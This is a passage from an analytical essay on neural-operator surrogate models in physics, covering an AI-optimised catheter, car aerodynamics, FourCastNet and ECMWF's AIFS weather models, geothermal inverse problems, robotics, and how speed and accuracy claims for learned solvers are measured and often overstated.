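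The optimiser then searched for the shape that minimised the average distance bacteria swam upstream, at three flow speeds. It used BFGS, a refinement of the update rule which estimates the curvature of J as well as its slope. When no small change could improve the design, the program randomly nudged the best design so far and started again. The table shows the result for a channel 100 micrometres wide.

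| Dimension (micrometres) | Range in the training data | Optimised design |
|---|---|---|
| Height of ridge | 20 to 30 | 30.0 |
| Distance between ridges | 60 to 250 | 62.26 |
| Length of ridge's base | 15 to a quarter of the distance | 15.27 |
| Position of tip | Up to a quarter of the distance either way | −19.56 |

(One passage in the paper gives the base length as 12.27, below the lower limit.) The height limit stops the ridges from clogging the tube, and the distance limit stops the swirls behind neighbouring ridges from weakening each other.

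The search with the surrogate took about 1,500 steps and 15 seconds. The solver takes ten minutes per run, so 1,500 runs in sequence would have taken more than ten days. Generating the training data took 500 GPU-hours (ten hours on 50 GPUs), twice what those 1,500 runs would have needed on one GPU. The surrogate saved time mainly because the training simulations could run in parallel, whereas each step of a search has to wait for the one before. The whole process took less than a day. The preprint compared this with three days for a search using the solver, but the published paper omits that comparison.

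The first physical test used flat channels 20 micrometres deep, which the researchers watched under a microscope. All the upstream swimmers they tracked eventually turned back, but bacteria collected near a sharp corner, where the liquid barely moved. The team rounded the corners and scaled up the design. They 3D-printed tubes with internal rings one millimetre apart, and smooth tubes for comparison.

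Each tube ran from a pump to a reservoir of *E. coli*. After an hour, the researchers cut the tube into two-centimetre pieces, discarded the end pieces, and grew the bacteria from the others for 24 hours. With no flow, the ridged tubes had about a tenth as many bacteria as smooth tubes at the same positions. At 8.9 millilitres per hour, they had less than a hundredth as many. The figures are approximate, because the team recorded 30,000 colonies for any plate too crowded to count. Adults typically produce 25 to 60 millilitres of urine per hour, but contamination is worse when the flow is slow.

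The hundredfold reduction that Anandkumar cites is real, but only when liquid is flowing. It is less clear how much of it came from the AI. The researchers compared the optimised tube with a smooth one, not one with ordinary ridges, and in their simulations even simple symmetric ridges helped a great deal. They estimate that the optimised shape did about 20% better than shapes in the training data. Most of the benefit probably came from adding ridges, an idea the researchers had before they trained the network.

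The test was also short and covered only one species. Glenn Werneburg, a urologist who was not involved, called the results "pretty exciting" in Scientific American's *AI-Optimized Catheter Design Could Prevent Urinary Tract Infections without Drugs*, but noted that other species also infect catheters and that the films bacteria form there behave differently depending on the species. The catheter would still need clinical testing.

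### Car aerodynamics

Car designers face a harder prediction problem, because small swirls of air around the mirrors and wheels affect the drag on the whole car. *CIS-Transolver* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on three public sets of simulated cars. The paper's own model, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation, had the lowest error on all five tasks.

On the most detailed cars, its errors were still 14.1% for air pressure and 13.9% for air velocity. GINO, which Anandkumar's group has used for cars, had errors of 30% and 25%, and the Geo-FNO from the catheter study had errors of about 20% for both. All the models had only 180 of these cars to train on, so more data might have helped.

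The error in the drag can differ from the 14% error in the flow, because pressures that are too high in one place can offset those that are too low in another. The model may also make much the same mistake on two similar cars and still rank them correctly. But Liu and colleagues warn that a model that smooths out small features can hide the difference between two designs even when its overall error is low. They tested only the model's predictions and did not use it to improve a car.

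### How an optimiser exploits a model's errors

A surrogate that is accurate on average can still be unreliable in a search. Write its prediction as the true value plus an error:

Ĵ(p) = J(p) + e(p)

The optimiser searches for the design with the lowest Ĵ. A design can have a low Ĵ because J is low, which is what the engineer wants, or because e is strongly negative, and the optimiser cannot distinguish between the two cases.

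Suppose an engineer uses a model to compare ten equally good designs, and the model's errors vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 4%. On average, the design that looks best will appear about 6% better than it is. Comparing more designs increases this overestimate, to about 13% with 1,000 designs and about 19% with a million.

Gradients are another weak point, because a tiny error in a prediction can be a large error in its slope. Suppose the predicted peak temperature for the silicon strip is off by 0.001 sin 100y. The error is never larger than 0.001, but at y = 0.47 its slope is about −0.10, while the true slope is 0.06. The predicted slope is therefore negative, so the optimiser would move the component towards the middle of the strip, which is the hottest place for it.

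Errors also tend to grow outside the training data, where an optimiser often searches because the best design is rarely typical. Zhou and colleagues write in their preprint that their limits on each dimension kept the network within the range of its examples. Even so, the optimised ridges had the maximum height allowed and nearly the minimum spacing. The reported tip position is outside the stated range, which ends at about −15.6 for that spacing, though one of the figures may be a misprint.

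The simplest remedy is to run the final design through a numerical solver. The catheter team did this in ten minutes, and the solver's bacteria distribution confirmed the network's prediction. If the solver's result differs from the model's, the engineer can add the new solver run to the training data, retrain the model and resume the search. Checking the PDE residual is faster than a full solver run, but, as with training, a small residual doesn't guarantee a small error.

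Engineers can also make the optimiser avoid designs about which the model is uncertain. One way is to train several networks on the same data from different starting weights. They usually agree near their training examples and diverge farther away, so the optimiser can minimise

average prediction + k × spread of the predictions

where a larger k makes the search more cautious. This does not catch mistakes that all the networks share, such as those from an error in their common training data.

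A solver check also misses some of these problems if the same solver produced the data. The catheter simulations treated bacteria as tiny spheres in a two-dimensional channel, and the researchers intended them to guide the experiments, not to predict exact results for *E. coli*. Only a physical test could show whether the design worked with real bacteria. Anandkumar's essay describes a less successful case in materials science. Researchers on an AI project announced 2.2 million new structures, but later experiments showed that many of the materials did not work as predicted.

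A 3D-printed tube is cheap to test, but a new chip can take months to manufacture, so a chip maker can run only a few physical tests. To reduce the risk, it can first make small test structures, such as a single hot component with a thermometer beside it, and compare the measured temperatures with the model's predictions before committing to a full design.

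## Using the model for weather, energy and robotics

An engineer designing a chip knows exactly what object the model should simulate, but weather forecasters and geologists have to start from incomplete observations. Forecasters use scattered measurements of the atmosphere to predict what it will do next, and geologists use even fewer measurements to work out what lies underground.

Dastin reported that Accelerated Understanding thinks its AI can predict extreme weather, sift through geological data for energy companies and power robots. Neither Dastin's story nor the later interview in Business Standard contains a test result for any of these uses. The best evidence comes from earlier neural operators, especially those for weather.

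### FourCastNet

A weather agency makes a forecast in two stages. It first combines readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere at every grid point. This estimate is called the analysis. A numerical solver then steps the analysis forward in time. FourCastNet, which Anandkumar's team published in February 2022, replaced the solver with a neural network.

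Anandkumar calls FourCastNet the first fully AI-based weather model with high resolution. Weather scientists had generally thought that deep learning would need several fundamental breakthroughs, and perhaps decades, to compete with their solvers. According to Latent Space, her team took less than a year. She credits FourCastNet with leading Huawei and Google DeepMind to build weather models. Both published theirs in late 2022, which is consistent with her account.

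She also writes that FourCastNet correctly predicted Hurricanes Lee and Beryl several days before traditional models did, but warns that a few such successes aren't conclusive. With many storms and several competing models, some model will be the first to get each storm right. She says FourCastNet is tens of thousands of times as fast as traditional weather models, but doesn't name the traditional model or the hardware used in the comparison.

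The first FourCastNet produced one forecast at a time. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, forecasters prefer an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start or develop slightly differently. If 15 of 50 forecasts put a storm over Dublin on Friday, the forecaster can estimate the risk at about 30%.

### FourCastNet 3

The current version produces ensembles directly. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes a spherical neural operator that takes in 72 quantities, such as temperature, wind and humidity, at about a million points around the globe and predicts their values six hours later. Each step involves about 75 million values, a tiny fraction of five trillion. The model works as a rollout, with each output becoming the next input, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps.

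At every step, the model also takes in a pattern of random noise, and different noise leads to a different forecast. The training procedure scores the resulting ensemble at each point with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = average distance from the truth − ½ × average distance between forecasts

A lower CRPS is better. Suppose three forecasts give 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and the temperature turns out to be 22. Their average distance from the truth is 3 degrees and the average distance between pairs is 4.67, so subtracting half the second number from the first gives a score of 0.67. A single forecast of 21 degrees, their average, scores 1 because there is no spread to subtract. The CRPS therefore removes much of the incentive to predict a blurred average.

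However, this score treats each point separately, so shuffling the forecasts independently at every point would leave it unchanged, even though each map would become a meaningless patchwork. Bonev and colleagues therefore added a second term that scores the waves making up each map. Their best forecasts came from a model with four layers of local kernels for every layer that connects the whole globe.

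Training took about 90,000 GPU-hours in three stages. The data came from ERA5, a record of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining old observations with its physical model.

The researchers tested 50-member ensembles on the weather of 2020, which was not in the training data. FourCastNet 3 was more accurate than ECMWF's physical ensemble and nearly matched Google DeepMind's AI ensemble, GenCast, which was better at predicting temperatures near the ground. The spread of FourCastNet 3's forecasts was close to their actual error, so a forecaster could take its percentages fairly literally. The test used ERA5 as the truth, which may slightly favour models trained on it. The published model does not forecast rain, but its developers plan to add it.

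FourCastNet 3 produced a 15-day forecast in 60 seconds on one Nvidia H100 GPU. One forecast from the physical ensemble takes about an hour on 96 conventional processors, so the researchers report a 60-fold speed-up. Multiplied by the number of processors, it would be 5,760-fold. But the physical model's grid points are 9 kilometres apart, compared with about 28 for FourCastNet 3, so it has nearly ten times as many points at each altitude. Allowing for that reduces the figure to about 600. The researchers acknowledge the differences in hardware and resolution.

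FourCastNet 3 also ran for 60 simulated days, or 240 steps, in under four minutes. Its maps stayed sharp, while those of several competing models blurred or filled with small-scale noise. Because weather is chaotic, the map for day 60 shows possible weather, not an accurate forecast for that date.

Anandkumar attributes the stability to the spherical design and writes that other AI weather models blow up over long rollouts, but a newer ECMWF model weakens that claim. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead from a model without FourCastNet's spherical layers. The model takes 24-hour steps, so six weeks require about 40 steps instead of more than 160, which limits the build-up of errors. It matches the skill of ECMWF's physical ensemble from the second week to the sixth.

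### AI at weather agencies in late 2026

ECMWF now runs AI forecasts every day alongside its physical model. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) has issued single forecasts since February 2025 and ensembles of 51 forecasts since July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025).

Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the AI's errors in forecasts several days ahead are typically 5% to 15% lower than the physical model's. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, which they equate to matching the physical model's accuracy half a day to a day earlier.

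ECMWF has hosted FourCastNet alongside other AI models, but it built its own model, AIFS, to a different design. This qualifies Business Standard's remark that weather agencies have embraced Anandkumar's model. According to ECMWF, the ensemble version of AIFS has 229 million parameters and uses graph networks to read in and write out the data, with a sliding-window Transformer between them. Such a Transformer is practical on a grid the size of a weather map. AIFS is therefore strong evidence for AI forecasting, but not for the founders' view that physics needs a different architecture.

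Weather agencies also still use numerical solvers. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that AI weather models mostly rely on ERA5 and on analyses from ECMWF's physical model for both training and forecasting. In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues report that when they gave the first version of AIFS an analysis from an upgraded physical model, its errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%, so they had to train the second version on examples of the new analysis. In the announcement of both upgrades, AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF’s key forecasting systems IFS and AIFS*, ECMWF's director-general Florian Pappenberger stressed that the physical model was getting stronger too.

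ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype version of AIFS that learned from observations alone and does not need the analysis. It steps through the latest 30 hours of readings in six-hour blocks to estimate the state of the atmosphere, then predicts what the instruments will measure next. It can issue a forecast within minutes of new readings arriving. So far it uses only some of the available instruments, and it has to handle gaps, delays and faulty readings that a clean historical dataset would not contain.

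This is closer to what Accelerated Understanding would need for its other markets. Weather agencies have spent decades turning observations into complete maps, but geothermal companies have no comparable hourly analysis of the rock under Nevada.

### Extremes rarer than the training data

Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reported for NPR that hurricane forecasters increasingly rely on AI models. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, writes that by September, Google DeepMind's model had predicted the year's storm tracks more accurately than any other publicly available guidance. It also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

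Haiden and Chevallier found that AIFS located tropical cyclones much better than the physical model did but tended to underestimate their strength. Part of the reason may be that its grid points, about 30 kilometres apart, are too widely spaced to capture the narrow ring around the eye where a hurricane's strongest winds blow.

The hardest cases are "gray swans", storms or heatwaves more extreme than any in the training data. Anandkumar acknowledges that some AI weather models cannot forecast them, citing a 2025 study of tropical cyclones. The problem will grow as the climate warms and past weather becomes less useful for predicting future weather.

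Larger ensembles help with rare events that the model can simulate. If a storm has a 1% chance of developing, a 50-member ensemble has only about a 39% chance of including it. With 1,000 members, about ten should include it. FourCastNet 3 could produce those 1,000 forecasts in about 17 hours on one GPU, or in one hour on 17. But if the model makes every strong storm too weak, adding members won't correct the error.

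Another approach, rare-event sampling, keeps the physical model. Researchers start many simulations, stop those heading towards ordinary weather and make slightly altered copies of those heading towards an extreme. An AI can help choose which to continue. Physics World's *AI-enhanced rare-event sampling helps predict extreme weather* (2026) reports that combining AI with physical climate modelling in this way describes rare events more accurately.

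Anandkumar's answer is to train on the laws of physics, which will still hold in a hotter climate. That is a sensible reason to expect better extrapolation, but a weather model also needs approximate formulas for clouds and rain, which may not hold as well. Accelerated Understanding could test its model by removing the strongest hurricanes from the training data and then checking whether it can forecast them. Her Caltech group is also interested in irreversible shifts in the climate and other systems, and Caltech's *Forecasting Tipping Points with AI* (2026) describes early steps towards models that predict them.

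### Working back from measurements to rock

Forecasting works from causes to effects, while exploration for energy or minerals works backward from measurements at the surface or in a few wells to the rock that produced them. This inverse problem is difficult because very different rock structures can produce the same measurements.

Suppose the ground at a possible geothermal site is 10 °C at the surface and 20 °C at the bottom of a 200-metre well, a rise of 50 °C per kilometre. If the rock below is solid and uniform, it will be about 160 °C at three kilometres, hot enough to generate electricity. But the same two readings would also fit a site with porous rock below one kilometre, where circulating water evens out the temperature, and the rock at three kilometres would then be only about 60 °C.

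Geologists can deal with this by testing a large number of candidate structures. For each candidate m, a model calculates the measurement F(m) that it would produce, and a program compares this with the actual measurement d. The candidate's weight is proportional to

prior(m) × exp( −(F(m) − d)² / 2σ² )

The prior is how plausible the structure seemed before the measurement, and σ is the typical error. A candidate that predicts exactly 20 °C at the bottom of the well keeps its full prior weight. If σ is half a degree, a candidate that predicts 18 °C keeps only about 0.0003 of its prior weight, which practically rules it out. The developer can then judge how uncertain the site is from the weighted range of temperatures at three kilometres.

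If one candidate in a thousand fits, a geologist who wants a hundred good ones has to run the model 100,000 times. At an hour per run, a solver would need more than 11 years of computing. A surrogate that takes a tenth of a second per run would need less than three hours.

But the surrogate's own error limits how much the geologist can learn, even from a million fast runs. If the surrogate's predictions are typically off by one degree, σ has to include that error and rises to about 1.12 degrees. The candidate that predicted 18 °C then keeps 20% of its prior weight, so the well measurement no longer rules it out.

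A program could instead use gradients, as in chip design, to adjust one candidate until it fits. That takes far fewer runs but finds only one structure. Starting from uniform rock, the program would reach a perfect fit without trying a candidate that includes circulating water.

Computing can't show which of two structures is correct if both predict identical readings, but it can help a developer decide what to measure next. In the example, drilling a well 1.5 kilometres deep would show whether the temperature there is 85 °C or 60 °C. Portland State University's *How do you bet millions on heat you cannot measure?* describes an AI system that predicts underground temperatures, converts the uncertainty into a range of prices for the energy and recommends where to take the next measurement.

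Summify's summary of the founders' interview lists geothermal energy and critical minerals as areas where the company wants to analyse observations. It gives no example of a site or deposit that the model has helped to find.

Flowing water matters for minerals too, because it dissolves metals in one place and carries them to another. Murray describes a physics-informed neural network for this process, developed by the University of Houston and EMSL, a US government laboratory for environmental and molecular science. According to EMSL, the network reproduced complex underground chemistry with less computation than conventional simulation. This result is encouraging for learned physics models in general, but the network predicts the chemistry from known conditions. To find an unknown deposit, a geologist would still have to solve the inverse problem.

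### Stored carbon dioxide and fusion plasma

A company that stores carbon dioxide underground has to predict how far the gas will spread and how much the pressure will rise, so that the gas doesn't leak and the pressure doesn't crack the rock above. The physics resembles the Darcy flow in earlier examples, but with two fluids flowing through the same pores. Most of the rock again can't be observed directly, so the company can simulate the injection in thousands of possible versions of it and discard those that don't match the pressure readings as they come in from the wells.

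Anandkumar lists carbon storage among the fields that neural operators have transformed, citing a 2023 study that used nested Fourier neural operators. A nested model uses a coarse grid for the whole reservoir and finer grids around the wells, which saves computation where little is happening.

For carbon storage, she gives only her general speed-up range of ten thousand to a million times. Her essay doesn't identify the solver, grid or processors for this case, or give the size of the errors. Even the lower figure would cut a day-long simulation to about nine seconds, fast enough to make the search through possible rocks practical.

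Fusion has a stricter deadline, because a warning of a plasma disruption is useful only if it leaves time to react. Latent Space reports that neural operators predict disruptions a million times faster than "traditional simulation", again without naming the simulation. If the original took an hour, the neural operator needs less than four milliseconds, which might be fast enough to adjust the magnets. If it took a month, the neural operator needs 2.6 seconds, which would be useful for planning an experiment but probably too slow to prevent a disruption during one.

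Reactor operators would also want guarantees about a network that controls their reactor. Latent Space mentions TorchLean, another of Anandkumar's projects, which lets researchers write a neural network inside the proof checker Lean and prove limits on its behaviour. Such a proof could establish, for instance, that the network will never output a command for more than a certain current, but not that it models the plasma correctly.

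### Robotics

The founders have said least about robotics. Dastin's story only lists it among possible uses, and Summify's summary of the founders' longer interview does not mention it.

A physics model could predict things that a robot's camera does not show, such as how hard a gripper can squeeze a tomato before the skin splits, how a cable will bend when a robot pushes it into a socket, or how the air from a drone's rotors will rebound from a nearby wall. The robot could use these predictions to compare several movements before making one.

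To help control a robot, the model would have to run quickly. A robot that corrects its movements 200 times a second has five milliseconds for each correction. FourCastNet 3 takes about a second per step on a data-centre GPU, and an input of five trillion points would need a whole cluster. But a robot's problems are much smaller. A block with 50 grid points along each side has only 125,000 points, and a model that works at different resolutions could use a coarse grid for quick decisions, provided it was accurate on that grid.

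Robots also work with incomplete information. A camera may show the front of a carton but not whether it is full, so the robot has to infer that from other measurements, which is a small inverse problem. It could lift the carton slightly, measure the force and rule out weights that don't match the reading. Unlike a geologist, it can take another measurement almost immediately, but it may have only a fraction of a second to interpret the result.

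Contact is harder for neural operators because it changes motion abruptly. Suppose a ball hits the floor at 4 metres per second and bounces up at 3. If the model's inputs leave it unclear whether the ball has landed, and the model was trained to minimise average squared error, it may predict the average of the two velocities, half a metre per second downwards. The ball never has that velocity at that moment. A tiny change in a gripper's position can also determine whether it catches the edge of a box or misses it. The approximation theorem for neural operators covers only continuous operators, and Fourier layers represent sudden jumps poorly.

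Developers could have the model predict probabilities instead of averages, as FourCastNet 3 does. They could also use a neural operator for the smooth parts of the motion and separate rules for collisions. Accelerated Understanding has not said whether it does either.

The closest example to robotics in Anandkumar's essay is fluid control. Her group used neural operators with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to find ways to reduce drag in turbulent flow. Like a robot, the program has to choose actions based on predictions, but a fluid pushing against a wall involves none of the sudden contacts that make gripping difficult.

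The company's large model may be more useful before a robot starts work than while it is working. Engineers could use it to design a soft gripper, or to generate thousands of simulated grasps for training a smaller, faster network that runs on the robot. Neither job has a deadline of a few milliseconds, and engineers could check a sample of the predictions with a solver or a real gripper before relying on them.

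## How speed and accuracy claims are measured

An engineer who wants to replace a solver with a learned model needs to know how wrong the model's answers are and how much time it saves. Researchers often report these as two numbers, such as "1% error" and "1,000 times faster". Both depend heavily on how the researchers chose to measure them.

### What an error score can hide

The usual measure for physics models is relative error. If u_i is the true value at grid point i and û_i is the prediction, then

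relative error = √( Σ(û_i − u_i)² / Σu_i² )

A perfect prediction scores 0%, and a prediction of zero everywhere scores 100%. Some papers leave out the square root, which turns an error of 10% into 1%.

Relative error also depends on where the temperature scale starts. Suppose a chip is at 77 °C throughout and the model is off by 3.5 degrees. The relative error is 1% in kelvin, 4.5% in degrees Celsius, and 6.1% if the researcher counts only the rise above a room temperature of 20 °C.

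Averaging over the grid can hide a serious local error. Suppose a hot spot filling one ten-thousandth of a chip's volume is 80 degrees above room temperature, and the rest of the chip is 50 degrees above. A model that predicts 50 degrees above room temperature everywhere has a relative error of only 0.6%, although it is wrong by 30 degrees in the place most likely to fail.

Relative error can also penalise a useful prediction. If a model predicts a narrow pressure pulse with the right height and shape but places it slightly off, so that it doesn't overlap the true pulse, its relative error is 141%. A model that predicts no pulse at all scores better, at 100%. It therefore makes sense to score the position and height of sharp fronts separately.

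Small errors can also violate conservation laws. If a rollout model of the heated ring learns a weight R_0 of 1.001 instead of 1, it adds only 0.1% to the total heat at each step, but after 1,000 steps it has multiplied the total by 2.7. A tester can catch this by comparing the change in total heat with the heat that flowed in or out.

Finally, averaging over test cases can hide the cases that went badly. Wiesner and colleagues reported medians for their general physics model because every model they tested occasionally made severe mispredictions that distorted the mean. The median describes a typical case well, but it would barely change if those failures became ten times worse. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, found a similar pattern when a neural operator predicted the air pressure on cars. Its average error was moderate, but its errors on some cars were much larger,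 and the largest was on a tall vehicle with strong pressure changes over the hood.

### Comparing speed at equal accuracy

A solver can trade accuracy for speed by using a coarser grid or stopping its calculation earlier. Suppose it needs 100 seconds for an error of 0.01% and 1 second for an error of 1%, while a model reaches 1% in 0.01 seconds. The model is 10,000 times faster than the 100-second run, but a factor of 100 comes from allowing the model a larger error. An engineer who can accept a 1% error would use the solver's one-second run, so the real speed-up is 100.

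The solver must also suit the problem, since a poor choice can be orders of magnitude slower than a good one. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, Princeton physicists McGreivy and Hakim (2024) checked how often researchers met these two conditions. They looked for every paper available by April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a conventional solver's. They left out physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which were already known to be slower than solvers.

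One review found 82 papers, 76 of which claimed to beat a conventional solver. Of those 76, 60 (79%) compared their model with a solver that was inefficient, more accurate than necessary, or both. The comparison was doubtful in another two papers and seemed fair in the remaining 14. Papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, and the conventional solver did better in seven. The table shows four of the ten.

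| Learned method | Original result | Result against a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| FNO for two-dimensional flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet for a quantity carried along by a flow | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| DeepONet trained on Burgers' equation itself | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Neural network inside a coarse flow solver | Up to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |

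The FNO result came from the 2020 paper that introduced the method, in which the solver was timed on a 256 × 256 grid of 65,536 points. McGreivy and Hakim used a discontinuous Galerkin solver, which describes the flow inside each grid cell with a curved surface instead of a single value. It matched the FNO's accuracy with 7 × 7 cells and eight numbers per cell, or 392 numbers in all. The FNO was still seven times faster, but it ran on a GPU and the solver ran on a laptop CPU.

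The study also found signs that researchers leave out unfavourable results. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a solver, 80% mentioned speed or cost in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim compared these with 60 papers on PINNs, whose authors must have known their method was slower. Only 8% of the PINN papers mentioned it in the abstract, and only 12% mentioned it anywhere in the paper.

The ten repeated comparisons mostly used one- and two-dimensional problems in simple regions, where conventional methods are especially strong. The review also excluded weather, climate and the approximate turbulence equations common in industry. Its findings are a good reason to distrust a large speed-up reported without an accuracy figure, but they do not show that FourCastNet or a model for three-dimensional industrial problems is slower than claimed.

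### Replies from model builders

McGreivy and Hakim emailed the researchers whose papers they had judged and received 15 replies about 23 papers. Seven agreed and suggested improvements, six disagreed, and two supplied more information. McGreivy and Hakim changed six ratings and one of the ten repeated results in response.

Johannes Brandstetter, who builds such models, replied publicly. His own method was among the ten, and had gone from "much faster" than a conventional solver to about a thousand times slower. In *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024), he accepted that fair comparison was a problem but still called the field promising, and he asked for stronger benchmark problems.

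Andrew Stuart, a co-author of the original FNO paper, has since worked with Huang to test neural operators against strong solvers. They deliberately favoured the neural operators by leaving training out of the comparison. On all three test problems, the neural operators were faster at low to moderate accuracy, but the solvers did better at high accuracy.

For Darcy flow, the solver used multigrid, a method that removes broad errors on coarse grids and fine errors on fine ones. The neural operator needed more arithmetic than multigrid for the same accuracy but was still slightly faster on an ordinary processor. A GPU made it about ten times faster again because its calculations suit that hardware. However, its error levelled off, falling from 0.92% to 0.49% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 8,000 examples and reaching only 0.47% with a larger network. Refining the solver's grid could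 keep reducing its error, so the neural operator's speed doesn't help an engineer who needs an error of 0.1%.

For cars, the solver took 31 minutes on 256 processor cores to get within 12.06% of a longer reference run. The neural operator reached an error of 12.03%, although Huang and Stuart scored it against a public dataset instead of their own reference runs. The solver calculated the airflow all around the car, whereas the neural operator predicted only the pressure on the car's surface. Predicting only the pressure is a smaller task, though it saves time for an engineer who needs nothing else.

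### How many queries repay the training

A fair speed-up still leaves out the cost of building the model. The number of queries needed to break even is

N = (cost of training data + cost of training) / (solver cost per query − model cost per query)

where the solver is again as accurate as the model. In the earlier example, the model saves 0.99 seconds per query. If its data and training took 100 hours of computing, it breaks even after about 364,000 queries. Using the 100-second solver run in the formula would give only 3,600, so an unfair comparison makes the training look cheaper too.

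Even without counting its training, the network in the catheter study needed about 3,000 queries to break even by this formula. The search for the best shape used half that many.

Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, calculated how many queries eight designs, including four pretrained ones, needed to break even, running the models and solvers on the same type of GPU. Given 1,000 seconds for data and training, one design, a variant of the FNO, had an error of 0.73% on a simple two-dimensional flow and needed about 32,000 queries to break even. With 64,000 seconds, its error fell to 0.14%, but it needed 1.6 million queries. The full-accuracy solver took only 0.04 seconds per run, so each query could save very little time. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, put the break-even point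 for Darcy flow above 30,000 queries if the error must be below 1%.

Harder problems gave a more favourable result. Zhang and colleagues created BreakFlow, a benchmark in which fluid flows past several rectangular obstacles and an average solver run takes 137 seconds. Most models broke even after a few thousand queries. A coarser grid could not save much time, because the solver's error rose sharply even when it ran only 10% faster. The break-even number also fell when the researchers added dimensions, lengthened the simulation or made the flow more complex.

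This is the best argument in these studies for a model like Accelerated Understanding's, which the company intends for problems far larger than BreakFlow. But the models' errors rose as the problems became harder, and a model can break even quickly while being too inaccurate to be useful. Zhang and colleagues also left out the cost of pretraining, reasoning that many users share it. A customer who buys answers from the company does not pay for pretraining directly either, so that customer's formula should use the price per query and the cost of any fine-tuning.

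A deadline sometimes matters more than the break-even number. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) argues that total computation matters greatly in design work, whereas only the computation needed to run the model matters in short-term weather forecasting. The paper also distinguishes usefulness from accuracy. A model that gets individual eddies wrong may still be useful if it gets their long-term statistics right.

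Benchmarks have started to reflect these criticisms. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared, objective tests to address weak baselines and selective reporting. Zhang and colleagues published their data at several levels of solver accuracy, so others can find the solver run that matches a new model's accuracy with the least computation. Huang and Stuart released their solvers along with their neural operators.

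### Checking answers in use

The PDE residual is the quickest check on whether the model's latest answer is right, which an engineer can't determine from a benchmark score. To learn how well the residual tracks the error on a particular kind of problem, an engineer can first compare the two on a few hundred solved cases, then choose a residual threshold above which a solver should check the answer. Huang and Stuart point out that the residual can't readily be computed when a model predicts only part of the solution, such as the pressure on a car's surface, because the equation also involves the air around the car.

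A neural operator warm start uses the operator's prediction as a solver's first guess, instead of, say, zero everywhere. Many solvers turn the physics into a large system of equations, Au = b, where u lists the unknown values. They repeatedly compute the mismatch b − Au and improve the guess until the mismatch is small enough.

Suppose each round halves the error. A solver that starts with an error of 100% needs 20 rounds to reach one part in a million, while one that starts from a prediction with an error of 1% needs 14, or 30% fewer. To reach one part in ten billion, they need 34 and 27 rounds, so the saving falls to about 20%.

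In tests by Eshaghi and colleagues, starting the solver from a neural network's guess, called a warm start, saved as little as 25% in some cases, and the saving tended to shrink as they required more accuracy. In a simulation of rising smoke, a warm start cut the average time from 295 to 94 seconds, with a network trained on a 64 × 64 grid supplying guesses for a 256 × 256 one. Because the solver corrects the guess, a warm start is much safer on an unfamiliar grid than trusting the model's prediction directly.

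These savings may also depend on the choice of solver. Eshaghi and colleagues used the conjugate gradient method, with several standard ways of speeding it up, but left multigrid for future work. McGreivy and Hakim consider multigrid the best method for large problems of this type. Warm starts don't help solvers that calculate each new state directly from the previous one, like the simple rule for the rod, because those solvers don't start from a guess.

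The strictest form of assurance is a mathematical proof that a network's output stays within certain limits. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for producing such proofs. For example, if an input temperature x is between 20 and 22 degrees and one unit of the network computes 3x − 50, that unit's output must be between 10 and 16. The system carries such ranges through every layer until it has a range that contains every possible output of the network.

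The ranges can become too wide to be useful. If a later unit subtracts that output from itself, the result is always zero, but the simple method gives a range from −6 to 6. A better method keeps track of how each value depends on the input. George and colleagues verified none of 30 test cases for networks that recognise handwritten digits with the simple method, and six with the better one.

TorchLean was used to prove an upper limit on the PDE residual of a small network trained on Burgers' equation. Such a limit can cover a whole range of inputs, whereas an ordinary residual check covers only the points tested. But the proof applies to the network's mathematical definition, not to the GPU code that runs it. For now, the method suits a small network that controls a robot or reactor much better than one with a trillion parameters.

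### A test for a five-trillion-point model

A convincing test of Accelerated Understanding's model would cover several kinds of physics, since the company says one model can handle them all. The choice of solvers in the first three rows of this proposal is based on McGreivy and Hakim's advice about which methods are strongest for which equations.

| Task | Solver for comparison | Scores besides relative error |
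|---|---|---|
| Heat in a stack of chips | Multigrid | Peak temperature, position of the hot spot, heat balance |
| Turbulent air behind a car mirror | Discontinuous Galerkin, on GPUs | Drag, energy in waves of each length, time until the forecast fails |
| Shock wave from a rocket nozzle | Finite-volume method designed for shocks | Position of the front, highest pressure, mass balance |
| Heat, current and stress in one chip | The best coupled solver that independent engineers can find | Error in each quantity, number of new training examples needed |

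The company would run each task with 375, 750 and 1,500 points along each of the four axes, or about 20 billion, 316 billion and 5 trillion points in total. The smallest size is already in the range where industrial problems begin, by Anandkumar's account to Latent Space.

An outside group would choose the test cases after the company had fixed the model's weights, and would make a third of them more extreme than anything in the training data. Each task needs about 1,000 cases at the smallest size. If the model fails badly once in a hundred times, 1,000 cases should include about ten failures, but ten cases would have only a 10% chance of including any. Ten are enough at the largest size, where the main question is whether accuracy holds up. The group would publish the median, the 99th percentile and the worst result for each score.

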